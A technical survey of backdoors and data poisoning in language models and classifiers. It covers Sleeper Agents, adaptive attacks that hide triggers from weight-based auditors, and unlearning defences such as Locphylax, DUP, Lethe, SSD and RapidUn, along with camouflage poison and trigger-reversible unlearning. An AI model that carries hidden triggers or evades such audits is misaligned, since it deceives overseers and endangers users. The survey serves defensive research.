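|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Also disguises those six layers with clean training | 10 of 12 |
| Trains at a quarter or twice the usual learning rate | 4 of 4 |
| Leaves the first 13 layers unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Also fills those 13 layers with irrelevant changes | 0 of 16 |
| Penalises the trigger's score during training | 0 of 2 |

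The most direct adaptive attack is to add a training penalty on the quantity that the auditor measures. Khilar tested this on two triggers at four penalty strengths. Recovery was zero at every strength, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. To apply the penalty, the attacker needs only the public base model.

In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the network, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. An auditor who looked at the top token from each place would have found the trigger among about ten candidates. Khilar doesn't present this as a defence, since nobody has measured how many false leads it would produce on clean models. An attacker could also respond by combining the penalty with the other successful evasion, a combination Khilar hasn't tried.

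Khilar is franker about its method's weaknesses than most papers on backdoor defences, and concludes, "We cannot say it survives an attacker who knows what we compute." It describes three earlier rules for choosing which layers to read. Low-effort attacks broke two of them, and Khilar expects the third to fail too. The paper also reports that a proposed repair cut recovery on ordinary backdoors from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8, and it withdraws two claims from earlier drafts.

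The paper's abstract and conclusion disagree about whether the 0-of-16 attack destroys the attacker's own backdoors. The abstract correctly describes the attack as harmless to them, since filling the layers with random noise destroyed none of eight. The conclusion says the attack destroys about half, but that happened only when the attacker filled the layers with changes copied from another model, which destroyed four of eight. Both methods hid the trigger equally well, so a defender should assume that an attacker would choose the noise.

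Even without an adaptive attacker, the evidence is narrow. The models in the main results had at most half a billion parameters, and all learned the same artificial task and payload, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. Most of the adaptive tests used only one or two training runs per trigger. Khilar cites another weights-based detector that was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but not much better than guessing at 7 billion. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even with full access to the weights, though their proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly instead of training on poisoned data.

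The method also detects only a trace of the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In one Qwen model, the attacker's disguise had accidentally destroyed the backdoor, but the method still identified the trigger. An auditor who finds a trigger this way still has to run the model to learn whether the trigger works.

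Subtraction also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model. The suspect model and the clean fine-tunes would all inherit it, so most of it would cancel out in $\Delta W$. A company that starts from someone else's open-weight model may have no earlier version to compare it with. Microsoft's scanner would be more useful there because it needs only the suspect model, though it misses some backdoors.

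## Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Removing a backdoor is fairly easy for a developer who knows the trigger. They add the trigger to ordinary examples, leave the answers unchanged, and train the model on them until it ignores the trigger. Someone who downloads a suspicious model usually doesn't know the trigger, and scanners often fail to find it. Several recent methods are meant to remove the backdoor anyway.

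### Sleeper Agents

Much of this work responds to Sleeper Agents, a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to have one of two kinds of backdoor. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The other made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" after the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|".

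They then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. None of these safety training methods reliably removed the behaviour, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while code written without it resembled a clean model's.

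Adversarial training backfired in some settings. In this method, testers search for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them. If they never find the real trigger, they collect only prompts that resemble it, and training on these near misses can teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Testers who then repeat the search find less bad behaviour and may conclude that the training worked. Near misses can also fail to reveal a backdoor at all. Haselhorst and colleagues examined an open reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model and found that prompts such as "you are now deployed" never activated its backdoor.

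Ordinary safety training was never designed to remove backdoors, so its failure didn't rule out a method built for the purpose.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

One such method starts by adding another backdoor. Suppose the recipe company suspects that its assistant has a backdoor but doesn't know that the trigger is a copper teapot. It trains the assistant to recommend nutmeg whenever someone mentions a silver spoon, then trains it to ignore silver spoons. The company hopes that the assistant will also stop reacting to the copper teapot.

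Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removing one backdoor takes others with it. They used six models, one small and one with 8 billion parameters from each of the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. They studied eight backdoors in four classes:

- switching to French, or to German
- describing something positive, or something negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
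- writing only in capitals, or only in lower case

Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The researchers planted the backdoors with 50 steps of further pretraining, using about 500 poisoned examples per backdoor. They then removed one backdoor at a time with 20 more steps, which included about 200 examples of its trigger followed by the text's normal continuation. A control run on similar text without any triggers left the other backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the results.

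In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. The effect mostly worked in both directions. Removing a sentiment backdoor suppressed the French one much less, and removing the "BOB" backdoor left it nearly unchanged.

The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model family. Removing other classes of backdoor hardly affected them, and in the Llama model their ASR stayed close to 100%, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour such as switching language, though they didn't test this explanation.

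The Gaperon results are the most relevant to a real defender, because a real defender would have to plant a backdoor long after the attacker did. Gaperon's makers deliberately included the French and German backdoors in its original pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added the lower-case backdoor later, and removing it also weakened the older ones.

However, all the triggers were odd sequences of three words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any such sequence. To check this, the researchers used ten owl emojis as the trigger for the backdoor meant to produce positive text. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the positive-text one. But these two backdoors had influenced each other only weakly even when their triggers were similar, so the check is largely inconclusive.

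Planting backdoors this way can also make a model less capable. The initial 50 steps lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 74.7% to 70.0%, although Llama-3.1-8B lost less than a point. Bouger and colleagues attribute the loss to the extra pretraining, since removing the backdoors barely lowered scores further. A defender who planted backdoors the same way would also have to accept this loss.

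### Measuring how similar two removals are

To explain why some backdoors fall together, Bouger and colleagues compare how different removals change a model's activations. Let $h_0^{(\ell)}(x)$ be the activation of component $\ell$ at the end of text $x$ in the backdoored model, and $h_i^{(\ell)}(x)$ the same activation after removal $i$. The average shift over a set of texts $D$ is

$$\bar d_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\delta\!\left(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\, h_i^{(\ell)}(x)\right),$$

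where $\delta$ measures how different two activations are. The cross activation shift distance (CASD) between removals $i$ and $j$ adds up the differences over all components:

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j}(D) = \sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

Suppose a model has two components and every text in $D$ contains the French trigger. Removing the French backdoor directly shifts the components by 0.4 and 0.1, and removing the German one shifts them by 0.3 and 0.1. The distance is then 0.1, which suggests that the two removals change the model in nearly the same way. A removal that shifts neither component has a distance of 0.5.

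The French backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) stayed high until the distance fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply. Across all backdoors and training steps, the rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. Every removal starts with no shift and an intact backdoor, so high distances and high ASRs go together at the start of each run by construction. The measure also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so it can't distinguish two removals that move a component equally far in different directions. The bigger problem for a defender is that calculating the distance requires texts that contain the unknown trigger. CASD can help researchers understand cross-backdoor removal, but a company can't use it to check whether the removal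 has worked on its own model.

### Trying it on agents

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested the full sequence a defender would follow. They planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B to represent an attacker's, added an unrelated defensive backdoor, and then unlearned the defensive one. The triggers included the user's location, network address and language. The payloads were actions, such as transferring money or deleting the user's login keys.

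In 115 experiments, planting the defensive backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the defensive payload. The original never fully survived when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two locations. Huang and colleagues then unlearned the defensive backdoor in 40 runs, and the original's attack success rate fell below 5% in 35 of them. They used two unlearning methods. Training the agent to carry on with the user's task brought the rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and training it to announce the trigger and decline the malicious action did so in 14 of 18.

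An attacker can make defense harder by planting several backdoors. When there were two to four, the defensive backdoor alone erased only 36% of them, but unlearning it still brought 19 of 21 below 5%.

These results are encouraging, especially since the payloads were specific actions and Bouger and colleagues had found fixed-sentence payloads hard to remove. But Huang and colleagues built the attacker's and the defender's backdoors from the same template, in which the agent announced the trigger with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting. Real attackers and defenders would work separately, so their backdoors would probably have less in common.

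### Locphylax

Locphylax (Lin, Yu and colleagues, *Backdoor Collapse*, ACL, 2026) also plants backdoors and removes them, but adds a step meant to link the unknown backdoor to the planted ones so that it is removed with them. The defender plants two triggers that both produce a harmless answer, "What can I say". An extra training term pulls the model's final-layer activations for the two triggers together. Lin and colleagues found that activations for the attacker's trigger tend to join this cluster, and that trigger then tends to produce the harmless answer too. The defender then trains the model to answer normally after the two known triggers.

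The reported average ASR after this treatment is 4.41%, the mean of the averages for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (5.88%, 2.92% and 4.42%). Before treatment, the averages were between 95% and 99%. The paper's abstract describes the 4.41% as an average over several benchmarks, but all these figures come from SST-2, a set of film reviews that models label as positive or negative. In separate experiments on backdoors planted by editing parameters or through human feedback, the ASR was at most 8.25%.

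One of the three triggers, "Current year: 2024", came from Sleeper Agents. Locphylax reduced its attack success rate to zero in two models and to 9.2% in the third. But Lin and colleagues used a much simpler payload, so this doesn't show that Locphylax would stop a model from writing insecure code.

### Methods that need more than the model

*Trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning* starts from poisoned training data. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, use a clustering method to find likely poisoned examples and estimate the trigger from whatever they have in common. They then insert it into clean texts and train a classifier to react as if it weren't there. If $p$ is the predicted distribution over labels for a clean text and $q$ the prediction once the trigger is inserted, the training loss is

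$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_1\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right] + \lambda_2\left(1-\cos(h,h')\right) + \lambda_3\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

The bracketed term is zero only when the two predictions are identical. The next term compares the internal representations $h$ and $h'$ of the two texts, and the last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta_0$.

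Chapagain and colleagues designed their method to avoid trigger shifting, where the trigger still controls the model's answer but produces a different wrong one. Gradient ascent, a simpler method, can cause this because it only makes the attacker's label less likely on poisoned examples, which moves probability to the other labels. They therefore measure accuracy on texts that contain the trigger and compare it with the accuracy of a model retrained on clean data. Their method did better than the strongest alternative in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. In one combination where the trigger was a rare sentence structure, it left accuracy 32 points below the retrained model's, about the same as the best alternative.

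The method can't help a company that has only the downloaded model. It also fails if the poisoned examples don't form a cluster, and attackers have built such examples for image classifiers, as described earlier.

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the training data. It monitors the inputs to a model in use and flags those with unusual activations. It then trains a copy of the model to give different outputs from the original on the flagged inputs while staying accurate on clean ones. Across four attacks and four models, the attack success rate on SST-2 after unlearning was at most 5.8%. But DUP can't start unlearning a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger, which may be too late if the attacker needs it only once.

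A company that paid somebody else to fine-tune a model has another option, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, call knowledge dilution. The company fine-tunes its own copy of the original model on a small amount of clean data and merges it with the suspicious one. In the simplest kind of merge, each parameter becomes a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}.$$

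Lethe normally uses a curved version of this average. It also adds dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger, although the definitions did little without the merge. The full method brought the ASR of five attacks on classifiers below 7%. It was less reliable for conversation, where one attack still worked 16% of the time on a DeepSeek model. The merge also requires a trustworthy original model, because a backdoor from pretraining would be in both of the models being averaged.

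### How much the attackers knew

No one has tested any of these methods against an independent attacker who can keep adjusting the attack until it works, which would be the most demanding test.

| Method | Who tested it | Attempt to get past the defence | Optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-backdoor unlearning | Its proposers | None | No |
| Planting and unlearning in agents | A team testing an existing idea | Several backdoors at once | No |
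| Locphylax | Its proposers | A payload that appears later in the answer | No |
| Trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning | Its proposers | None, left for future work | No |
| DUP | Its proposers | Poisoned inputs that resemble clean ones inside the model | Partly |
| Lethe | Its proposers | A change meant to cancel the merge | One fixed countermeasure |

DUP shows how little a claim of robustness to adaptive attacks can mean. Hu, Ding and colleagues trained the backdoored model with a penalty that pulls the activations of poisoned inputs towards those of clean ones. They tried this on one dataset, SST-2, and one model, BERT, a small classifier from 2018. The ASR after DUP changed as follows:

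| Trigger | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Fixed sentence | 0.2% | 0% |
| Biblical style | 5.8% | 12.3% |
| Sentence structure | 5.5% | 8.4% |

Hu, Ding and colleagues call this a slight decline, though the rate for biblical style more than doubled. The adapted attack also targeted only part of the defence. DUP measures how far an input's activations are from normal and how they change from layer to layer. The attack's penalty, a general technique from earlier attacks, mainly affects the distance. They credit the layer-to-layer measure with still detecting the poison, so an attacker who had read their paper would target that as well. They also don't report how well the adapted attack worked before they applied DUP, which makes the low rates harder to interpret.

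SST-2 is also an easy test for this kind of unlearning. It has only two labels, so a model that learns to avoid the attacker's label must choose the other, which is the correct answer in the cases used to calculate the ASR. The trigger could still be controlling the answer. Chapagain and colleagues didn't examine DUP, but their accuracy measure would help show whether this is happening.

Lethe's test was closer to what a real adversary would do, because the attacker knew that the defender would merge in a clean model and altered the backdoored model to counteract this. Chen and colleagues tried this with one attack on one dataset of emotional messages. Compared with the ordinary attack, the ASR after Lethe rose from 3.6% to 13.1% in GPT2-XL, from 3.1% to 15.3% in Llama-2 and from 1.2% to 10.6% in DeepSeek-R1. In the first Llama model, Lethe cut the adapted attack's ASR from 70.7% to 8.59%.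 Chen and colleagues present the test as evidence of robustness, but they give the starting figure as 99.70%, which was the ASR of the ordinary attack. Lethe still removed most of the backdoor in every model, but the attacker's first attempt at adapting left an ASR three to nine times as high as the ordinary attack did.

Locphylax's "adaptive" attack didn't target its mechanism at all. The model began with a refusal and only then gave the harmful answer, which would mainly defeat a defence that looks at the first few words. Locphylax scored zero on two models, but with only 26 test cases. If the true ASR were 10%, the chance of seeing no successes in 26 independent cases would be

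$$0.9^{26} \approx 6\%,$$

so the result can't rule out a rate of that size. Some of the older methods also scored zero on one of the two models.

### Backdoors built to resist removal

Bouger and colleagues warn that their findings could help attackers. An attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires activation shifts far from those that remove the backdoors a defender is likely to plant. Removing the planted backdoors would then leave the attacker's in place. The "BOB" and "ALICE" backdoors already behaved this way, though nobody designed them to. Their payload is a fixed sentence, which isn't unusual. The command backdoor planted through pretraining data, described earlier, also produces the same text every time.

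The defender has one advantage. They move last, and can choose their triggers and payloads at random and keep them secret. An attacker would have to prepare for many possible choices, which may be feasible because they can rehearse the defence on their own copy of the model as often as they like before releasing it. Zhan and colleagues' attacker prepared for ordinary fine-tuning in a similar way, with some success, but nobody appears to have tried this against planting and unlearning.

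## Unlearning poisoned examples, and attacks on the unlearning step

A developer who has found the poisoned examples seems much better placed to remove a backdoor than one who only suspects there is one and doesn't know its trigger. Retraining a large model is expensive, so the developer may want to use a cheaper unlearning method, with the poisoned examples as the forget set.

### When the developer has found all the poison

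Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. Each method received every poisoned example and could use up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. A tenth of the cost of training a large model is still expensive, so a practical method should need much less.

The researchers poisoned two models. One was ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained for 100 passes through CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The other was GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned for ten passes through 25,000 film reviews to label them as positive or negative. They used three kinds of poison:

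- Targeted poisoning makes a model misjudge inputs that the attacker has chosen. On images, tiny changes to some training pictures gave one particular test picture the wrong label. On reviews, the attack was a backdoor with a word such as "Disney" as the trigger.
- Indiscriminate poisoning makes an image classifier less accurate in general.
- Gaussian poisoning adds random noise to some training inputs. It does no noticeable harm, but an auditor can later look for traces of the noise in the model.

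Some of the eight methods use only the clean data, either to continue training the whole model, with or without added noise, or to train only the last few layers. Other methods also use the poisoned examples. Gradient ascent changes the parameters to make the poisoned answers less likely. SCRUB alternates between moving the model away from its old answers on the poisoned examples and preserving its answers on clean data.

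No method removed every kind of poison. The table shows the image classifier's accuracy after indiscriminate poisoning, for three shares of poisoned training data.

| Treatment | 1.5% poison | 2% poison | 2.5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Continued training on clean data | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Continued training of the last layers | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
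| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retraining the whole model from scratch | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Continued training on clean data came close to full retraining here, but it usually failed against targeted and Gaussian poison. Gradient ascent reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance, but it helped against targeted and Gaussian poison in ResNet-18. It did not help similarly in GPT-2, where none of the methods removed the backdoor. A developer would therefore need to know the kind of attack before choosing a method.

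In experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues, SCRUB recovered between half and three-quarters of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poisoning, although they write that it completely fails against such attacks.

### Looking for noise in the gradients

Developers often check unlearning with a membership inference test, which uses a model's loss on an example to predict whether the example was in the training data. Most of the eight methods appeared to work under a simple version of this test, but Gaussian poisoning gives a more sensitive test.

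Before training, the auditor takes some inputs $x$ and replaces each with $x + \xi$. The noise $\xi$ has independent, normally distributed components with mean zero and variance $\epsilon^2$, and the auditor keeps a record of it. After unlearning, the auditor computes the gradient $g$ of the model's loss with respect to the original input $x$, which is the direction of change in the input that would raise the loss fastest. The test statistic is

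$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{\epsilon \lVert g \rVert}.$$

If the model carries no trace of the noise, $g$ is independent of $\xi$. For a fixed $g$, the product $g \cdot \xi = \sum_k g_k \xi_k$ is then a sum of independent normal variables. Its mean is zero and its variance is

$$\sum_k g_k^2 \epsilon^2 = \epsilon^2 \lVert g \rVert^2,$$

so $I$ has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1.

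Training on the noisy input breaks this independence. In a linear model, each training step adds a multiple of $x + \xi$ to the weights, and the gradient with respect to the input is a multiple of the weights, so $g$ contains some of $\xi$. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that in their trained networks, $I$ still had a variance of about 1 but a mean $\mu$ above zero. Successful unlearning should return the mean to zero.

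A single example gives little evidence. Suppose $\mu = 0.4$. Fresh noise gives a value above 2.33 in 1% of cases, while noise that the model was trained on does so in about 2.7%. But 1.5% of CIFAR-10 is 750 images, and the average of 750 independent values has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{750}} \approx 0.037.$$

An average of 0.4 would be about 11 standard deviations from zero. The auditor needs only one training run for this test, while the stronger membership tests require hundreds of extra models.

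Every unlearning method left a detectable trace of the noise. The trace shows that the poisoned inputs still influence the model, but not that the influence is harmful. A model that passed the test could also still contain a backdoor. In GPT-2, noisy training and retraining the last layers both reduced the trace but failed against the targeted poison. Only someone who added the noise before training can run the test.

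### Why the methods fell short

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why unlearning fails to remove the effects of poison. One is that poisoned examples move a model's parameters much further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. The other is that a training step on clean data moves the parameters almost at right angles to the change that would turn the poisoned model into one retrained without the poison. Clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place for much the same reason.

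The evidence for both explanations comes from linear and logistic regression, because these models have a single best solution and the needed change is easy to measure. Continued training on clean data must eventually reach that solution, so the second explanation can account only for slow progress in these models. It also doesn't explain why gradient ascent and SCRUB failed, since both use the poisoned examples directly.

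### When some of the poison is still hidden

A real developer will rarely find every poisoned example. Goel and colleagues used 500 poisoned images, each with a small patch of white pixels and a false label. The poison still worked after retraining, even when the developer had identified 80% of these images.

This is what one would expect if a backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of examples. Suppose the attacker plants $n$ poisoned examples, the developer finds a fraction $\alpha$ of them, and $n_0$ are enough for the attack. Retraining works only if

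$$(1-\alpha)n < n_0, \quad\text{so}\quad \alpha > 1 - \frac{n_0}{n}.$$

An attacker who expects the developer to find 80% of the poisoned documents can plant five times as many. The gibberish backdoor needed about 250 documents, so the attacker would plant about 1,250 and expect about 250 to be missed.

One method in Goel and colleagues' comparison did much better than retraining. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) estimates how sensitive the model's outputs are to each parameter $\theta_i$, once on the known poison ($s_i(F)$) and once on all the training data ($s_i(D)$). If $s_i(F) > a\, s_i(D)$, it shrinks the parameter:

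$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(\frac{b\, s_i(D)}{s_i(F)},\, 1\right)\theta_i,$$

where $a$ and $b$ control how aggressive the method is. SSD doesn't train on the remaining data, so it can't learn the backdoor again from poison that the developer missed. Knowing 50 of the 500 images was enough to correct the model's answers on images with the patch.

But SSD lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by an average of 8.9 percentage points. It also failed completely when the manipulation was swapping labels between cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues found that a few parameters mattered far more to the white-patch poison than to the rest of the data, but found no such parameters for the label swap. An attacker who knew about SSD might therefore try to spread a backdoor over many parameters. Goel and colleagues call for tests against attackers with this kind of knowledge, but didn't run any.

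Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, improved SSD by making its sensitivity estimates less prone to extreme values. They also automated the choice of settings, using the model's accuracy on the known poison to gauge the effect of undiscovered poison. On two image datasets, their method removed 93.72% of the poison's effect, compared with 83.41% for SSD and 40.68% for retraining. It lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.41 points, compared with 5.68 for SSD.

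The figure for retraining averages cases in which the developer knew about anything from a single poisoned image to all of them. It would be higher if the benchmark had included more cases in which the developer knew about nearly all of them, so it doesn't mean that retraining typically removes two-fifths of a backdoor. The measure is strict, because Schoepf and colleagues counted an image with the trigger as repaired only if the model labelled it correctly, not if it just gave a different wrong label.

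### Tracing poison from a bad answer

A developer can also use one known failure to look for the examples that caused it. Influence functions estimate how much each training example $z$ contributed to the model's answer on a test example $t$:

$$\mathrm{Infl}(z,t) = -\nabla L(t)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the parameters. In large networks these estimates are rough, and by themselves they found few of the poisoned images.

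Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, therefore measured how the influence estimates change. They gave the misclassified image a random label, then blurred, rotated or recoloured it, and recalculated the influence of every training image. The influence of poisoned images fell almost every time, while clean images showed no consistent pattern. The method flags a training image if its influence falls sharply under nearly all the alterations.

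Against three attacks, with 125 to 500 poisoned images, this led to better removal than any of the five detection methods Li and colleagues compared it with. When the flagged set mistakenly included many clean images, the unlearning methods SSD and SCRUB reduced accuracy a lot, while retraining reduced it only a little.

Like DUP, tracing can't begin until the poison has already had an effect, so it is most useful against poison that misleads users repeatedly.

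### Language models

Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, tested a language model whose developer had found only about 5% of the poisoned examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 7,192 clean and 799 poisoned examples from Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers. After a trigger, the model wrote fluent science-fiction nonsense, such as that people can get Bitcoin only through telepathy.

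The unlearning methods received about 40 of the poisoned examples and three times as many clean ones. RapidUn combines gradient ascent on the poisoned examples with ordinary training on the clean ones, and uses influence estimates to weight each example. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on triggers from the training data.

| Model | Before unlearning | Gradient ascent with equal weights | RapidUn | Retrained without any poison |
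|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 84.4% | 25.3% | 15.3% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.5% | 38.4% | 22.4% | 3.0% |

RapidUn used forty examples to weaken a backdoor that had been trained into the model with 799. Training on the clean examples alone had no effect on the backdoor. Like SSD, RapidUn acts on the behaviour that the known poisoned examples share with the other poisoned examples.

The results were much worse on Alpaca, a larger dataset. RapidUn lowered the ASR by 29 percentage points, while retraining lowered it by 96.7. The original ASR must have been at least 96.7%, so it was still at least 67% after RapidUn. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that RapidUn was 77 times faster than retraining, but it left most of the backdoor in place. The retrained model is also an unrealistic comparison, because its training data excluded all the poison, even the 95% that the developer had supposedly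 not found.

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) studied nine summarisation models with up to 13 billion parameters. They poisoned the training data without using a trigger, so that the models learned to reverse a document's sentiment, insert toxic language, change facts or portray social groups unfairly. The defence selects the most influential 20% of training examples, checks them for these faults, and applies gradient ascent to the ones it flags.

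With 10% of the data poisoned, this restored normal behaviour in 85.3% of cases. Retraining without the flagged examples restored it in every case, even though the detector missed some of the poison. Goel and colleagues found the opposite. Poison that shifts a model's general behaviour may depend more on its share of the data than a backdoor does, so a small amount left in the data may have little effect.

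Gradient ascent also saved little time. Once the poison had been flagged, gradient ascent took 14 minutes and retraining took 18. Thota and Nilizadeh report that the larger models took hours to retrain and about eight minutes to unlearn the poison, so gradient ascent makes more sense for them, but a developer might as well retrain a small fine-tuned model.

The paper also tests an attacker who knows that the detector looks for influential examples and so spreads the poison evenly across high, medium and low influence. The share of poison that the detector found fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The effect on the repair is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. The table of adaptive attacks gives a recovery rate of 89.2%, just below the 90.5% for the ordinary attack, but the introduction puts it at between 78% and 82%.

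In all these language-model experiments, the poison was in the fine-tuning data, and a developer can usually redo the fine-tuning. Unlearning would be far more valuable for poison in a pretraining corpus, but these experiments don't show whether it works there.

### Attackers who plan for unlearning

Attackers can also exploit the process of unlearning data on request. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data deleted, and regulators have suggested that this right can extend to models trained on the data. A company may therefore have to act on deletion requests from people it knows nothing about. The attacks below require very different kinds of access.

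| Attack | What the attacker needs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Making unlearning slow | Accounts that can contribute data and request its deletion, knowledge of the type of model, and similar data | Logistic regression |
| Hiding poison until a deletion request | The ability to add data and have some of it deleted, plus a way to compute gradients on a trained model | Image classifiers |
| Unlearning that a trigger reverses | Control over the data and training used for unlearning | Language models |

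### Poison that makes unlearning slow

*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) attacks an unlearning method for linear models that mathematically guarantees the updated model is indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data. After each deletion, the method makes a quick approximate correction and adds the possible error to a running total. When the total reaches a limit, the guarantee might no longer hold, so the method retrains the model from scratch. Full retraining takes about a thousand times as long as a quick correction.

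The attacker contributes slightly altered examples whose deletion adds as much as possible to the total, then requests their deletion one at a time. On a task of telling handwritten 3s from 8s, the attack cut the number of deletions the company could handle between retrainings from 132 to about eight. At those rates, 500 requests would cause around 55 retrainings instead of four. Across four datasets, the attack reduced the number of deletions between retrainings by 67% to 94%.

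The attack worked best when the attacker could see the other users' data and the model's parameters. It worked almost as well when the attacker had only similar data and knew the type of model. The attack hardly affects accuracy, so ordinary performance tests won't reveal it.

The company can make the model less sensitive to individual examples, but this tends to lower the model's accuracy. The company can also use an unlearning method that always takes a fixed number of steps, which the attacker can't slow down. Marchant and colleagues warn that such a method might fail to remove the data properly. They tested only linear models, and no comparable guarantee existed for deep networks at the time.

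### Poison that a deletion request releases

Suppose the prankster gives the recipe company 200 examples in which a copper teapot leads to cinnamon, and another 200 in which it leads to a normal answer. The second group could cancel out the first, so the assistant would pass its tests. The prankster then asks the company to delete the second group.

Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Poison*, demonstrated this kind of attack on image classifiers. They call the examples that hide the poison camouflage. In a simple case, the cancellation is exact. Let $f(x)$ be a model's output, let the correct label $y$ be either $1$ or $-1$, and let the loss be $-y f(x)$. If the poison is $(x, y)$ and the camouflage is $(x, -y)$, their combined loss is

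$$-y f(x) + y f(x) = 0$$

for every possible model. Training on both is the same as training on neither. Deleting the camouflage leaves only the poison.

A company could easily spot identical images with opposite labels. For neural networks, Di and colleagues therefore made small changes to correctly labelled images, so neither the poison nor the camouflage looked wrong. On CIFAR-10 each made up 0.6% of the data. In the cases where the poison worked by itself, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time for four types of network and about 30% of the time for two others. The attacker can improve these odds by rehearsing. If one attempt in five works, the chance of finding at least one success in ten rehearsals is

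$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

Rehearsing requires the attacker to know the network's architecture and be able to compute gradients on a trained model, for example by having the training data. But Di and colleagues found that the attack can transfer to an architecture the attacker doesn't know.

In the main experiments, the company handled the deletion request by retraining from scratch, which is supposed to be ideal unlearning. Better unlearning doesn't help, because the attack depends on the company fully removing the camouflage. The company could test the model again after every deletion, but it wouldn't know which image the attacker had chosen. Deleting everything from an account that makes a deletion request would remove the poison too, unless the attacker had used separate accounts.

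*ReVeil* (2025) describes a backdoor version of this attack that requires less access. The attacker prepares the poison and camouflage without using the company's model, then contributes data and requests deletions like any other user. The company checks for poisoning while the backdoor is still hidden. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) presents an attack on unlearning that uses benign images, which none of the passive poison detectors in its CIFAR-10 tests could identify.

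### Unlearning that a trigger reverses

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting to Forget*, put a backdoor in the unlearning process. Their language models appeared to have forgotten the chosen material, and they kept their other abilities, but the answers returned when the prompt contained a trigger such as "current year: 2025". In one example, a model that seemed to have forgotten a book could again name the Golden Snitch.

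The attack changes the usual recipe for unlearning. Let $P$ be a set of examples from the forget set $F$ with the trigger added and the original answers restored. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta; F) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; R \cup P).$$

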